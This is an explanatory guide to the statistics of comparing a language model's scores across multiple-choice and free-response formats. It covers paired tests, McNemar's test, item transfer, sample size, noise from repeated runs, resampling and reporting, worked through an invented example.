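| Correct in multiple choice | 310 | 70 | 380 |
| Wrong in multiple choice | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 350 | 150 | 500 |

Accuracy is 380/500 = 76% in multiple choice and 350/500 = 70% in free response. The six-point difference comes entirely from the 110 questions whose result changed with the format. The model answered 70 of these correctly only in multiple choice and 40 only in free response.

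To calculate the uncertainty, we score each question +1 if the model solved it only in multiple choice, −1 if only in free response, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.06, or 6 points. The variance is 110/500 − 0.06² = 0.2164, so the standard error of the average is √(0.2164/500), or 2.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, so it is 6 points plus or minus about 4.

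*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired method for comparing two models on the same questions. If the tester treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the margin would be 5.5 points instead of 4.1. The paired margin is smaller because a hard question tends to be hard in both formats, and this shared difficulty cancels out.

McNemar's test asks whether the 110 changed results are split more unevenly than chance would produce. If neither format were easier, each of these questions would be equally likely to favour either one, so about 55 would fall on each side. With b = 70 and c = 40, the test statistic is

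χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 30² / 110 = 8.2

A value this large would occur about 0.4% of the time if the formats were equally difficult. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this version of the test for programming problems under different prompts. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which compares two ways of scoring the same items, subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which makes the test slightly stricter. Here that correction would give 29²/110 = 7.6 and lead to the same conclusion. When few results change, an exact calculation from the binomial distribution is safer. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact calculation when fewer than 25 results change.

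McNemar's test measures the difference between a model's scores in two formats. Item transfer is needed to measure whether the model solves the same questions in both. If the model solved 100 of the 500 questions only in the first format and another 100 only in the second, McNemar's statistic would be zero even though 200 results had changed.

Item transfer from multiple choice to free response is 310/380 = 82%, compared with a base rate of 70%. In the other direction it is 310/350 = 89%, compared with 76%. Both are about 1.17 times the base rate. Of the 120 questions the model got wrong in multiple choice, it solved 40 (33%) in free response. This is well below the 82% for questions it got right, so a correct choice is evidence that the model can produce the answer.

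The same calculation shows how many questions a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% level, Miller's formula for one answer per question comes to

number of questions = 7.85 × variance of the paired differences / d²

With the variance from this example, detecting a six-point difference requires about 470 questions, and detecting a three-point difference requires about 1,900. Very small differences are impractical to detect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes two models whose results differed on 241 questions of a benchmark, with each model doing better on about half of them. Confirming the small difference between their scores would take about 2.4 million questions.

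### Separating noise from format with repeated runs

A model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next in the same format. Some of the 110 changed results would therefore have changed even if the format had stayed the same. The tester has to run each format at least twice to find out how many.

Suppose that on a second run the model again solves 380 questions in multiple choice and 350 in free response. It also solved 356 of the 380 (94%) and 320 of the 350 (91%) in the same format the first time. Transfer from multiple choice to free response was only 82%, so changing the format causes more failures than repetition alone would.

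Correlations give a more careful answer because they account for the base rates. Across the 500 questions, results correlate at 0.74 between the two multiple-choice runs, 0.71 between the two free-response runs, and 0.45 between the formats. Correcting for the unreliability of single runs raises the correlation between formats to 0.45 / √(0.74 × 0.71), or about 0.62. If noise were the only reason the formats disagreed, the corrected correlation would be close to 1.

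Repeated runs also make the estimate of the six-point gap more precise, but only up to a point. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise that comes from having tested one set of questions and not another:

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from the model's answers

In the example, each part is about half of the 0.2164. Averaging five runs in each format divides the second part by five and reduces the margin from 4.1 points to 3.2. With the same questions, even an unlimited number of runs would leave the margin at 2.9 points, so the tester needs more questions to reduce it further.

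Wang found that in comparisons between models, most of the noise usually came from the answers, so averaging helped a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two models typically had to be 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging, but only two to four points with both. It is not yet known whether the same holds for comparisons between formats.

Wang also warns against using the spread between runs as the only error bar, as some benchmarks do. A model that always gave the same answers would have no spread, yet its score on 100 new questions could easily differ by several points. Lowering the temperature (the randomness setting) doesn't solve this. Miller points out that it can change the score and turn noise in the answers into larger differences between questions, which averaging can't remove.

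If each of the 500 questions has three wordings, each format produces 1,500 results, but these are not independent. Treating them as independent could make the margin of error up to 1.7 times too small. The same problem arises when several questions share a passage. On one reading benchmark, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independence. The solution is to treat all wordings of a question, or all questions about a passage, as one unit. *evalci* (2026) is a software library for paired and grouped comparisons.

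### Testing whether the ranking holds

A rank correlation also needs a margin of error, and there are two sources of uncertainty. The models might have ranked differently on other questions, and other models might have shown a different pattern. The tester can estimate each by resampling:

1. Draw 500 questions at random from the 500, allowing repeats. Score every model on this set in both formats, and calculate Spearman's correlation between the two rankings.
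2. Repeat this a few thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the correlations shows how much the result depends on the questions.
3. Do the same with the original questions but draw model families, again allowing repeats, and include every model from each family drawn.

Families are the right unit of analysis because models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so twelve models from three families are closer to three independent cases than to twelve. Resampling is unreliable with so few families. It is better to leave out one family at a time and report how much the correlation changes.

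If the correlation is 0.9 overall but drops to 0.5 without one family of very weak models, the format that costs less to run can identify weak models but may not separate the strong ones. The tester should then recalculate the correlation for only the models someone would seriously consider using.

### When one cheap format is enough

After a paired pilot, a tester may be able to use the cheaper format alone for routine work. In the invented example, the model solves 82% of the questions in free response after a right choice and 33% after a wrong one. If it later scores M per cent in multiple choice on new questions of the same kind, its expected free-response score is

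0.82M + 0.33(100 − M) = 33 + 0.49M

A score of 80% would predict about 72%. This prediction holds only while the two rates stay the same. Training on multiple choice can change them, as it did for GLM4-9B, which improved on multiple choice but not on open answers. The rates also apply to only one model, so another model needs its own pilot.

One format is usually enough to track a model during training, rule out models that are clearly too weak, or choose between models whose scores differ by much more than scores changed between formats in the pilot. It is also enough when the model will be used in that format, such as to sort messages into fixed categories. It isn't enough to estimate an error rate in another format, choose between models with similar scores, or decide whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge.

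Even then, it makes sense to run a random sample of about a tenth of the questions in the target free-response format each time. If the results on that sample no longer match the prediction, the pilot is out of date.

Multiple choice is cheaper than free response when the tester reads only a single letter or its probability. But when Chandak and colleagues let 17 models write out their reasoning, free response with answer matching cost no more in total than multiple choice, and less with some graders. The models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider, and grading added little to the cost.

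### What to report

Most of the calculations above are impossible to repeat from two percentages. A report on an evaluation in several formats should therefore give:

- the intended use, the target format, and the size of gap that the tester decided in advance would matter
- the number of questions before and after each screening step, with scores in the original format for the questions that survived and those that didn't
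- the exact instructions, the room allowed for reasoning, the randomness setting and the number of runs
- the grading method and its error rate in each format, including how many responses it could not read
- the four counts for each pair of formats, from which readers can calculate accuracy, item transfer and McNemar's test
- the difference between scores with its margin of error, and the number of independent groups if questions share a passage or a source
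- rank agreement with the number of models and families, and with the range from resampling

Miller recommends printing the standard error beneath each score and adding a table of paired differences. Publishing the result for every question and run is even better. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* does this for all 19 of its models, so readers can recompute every figure without running a model.
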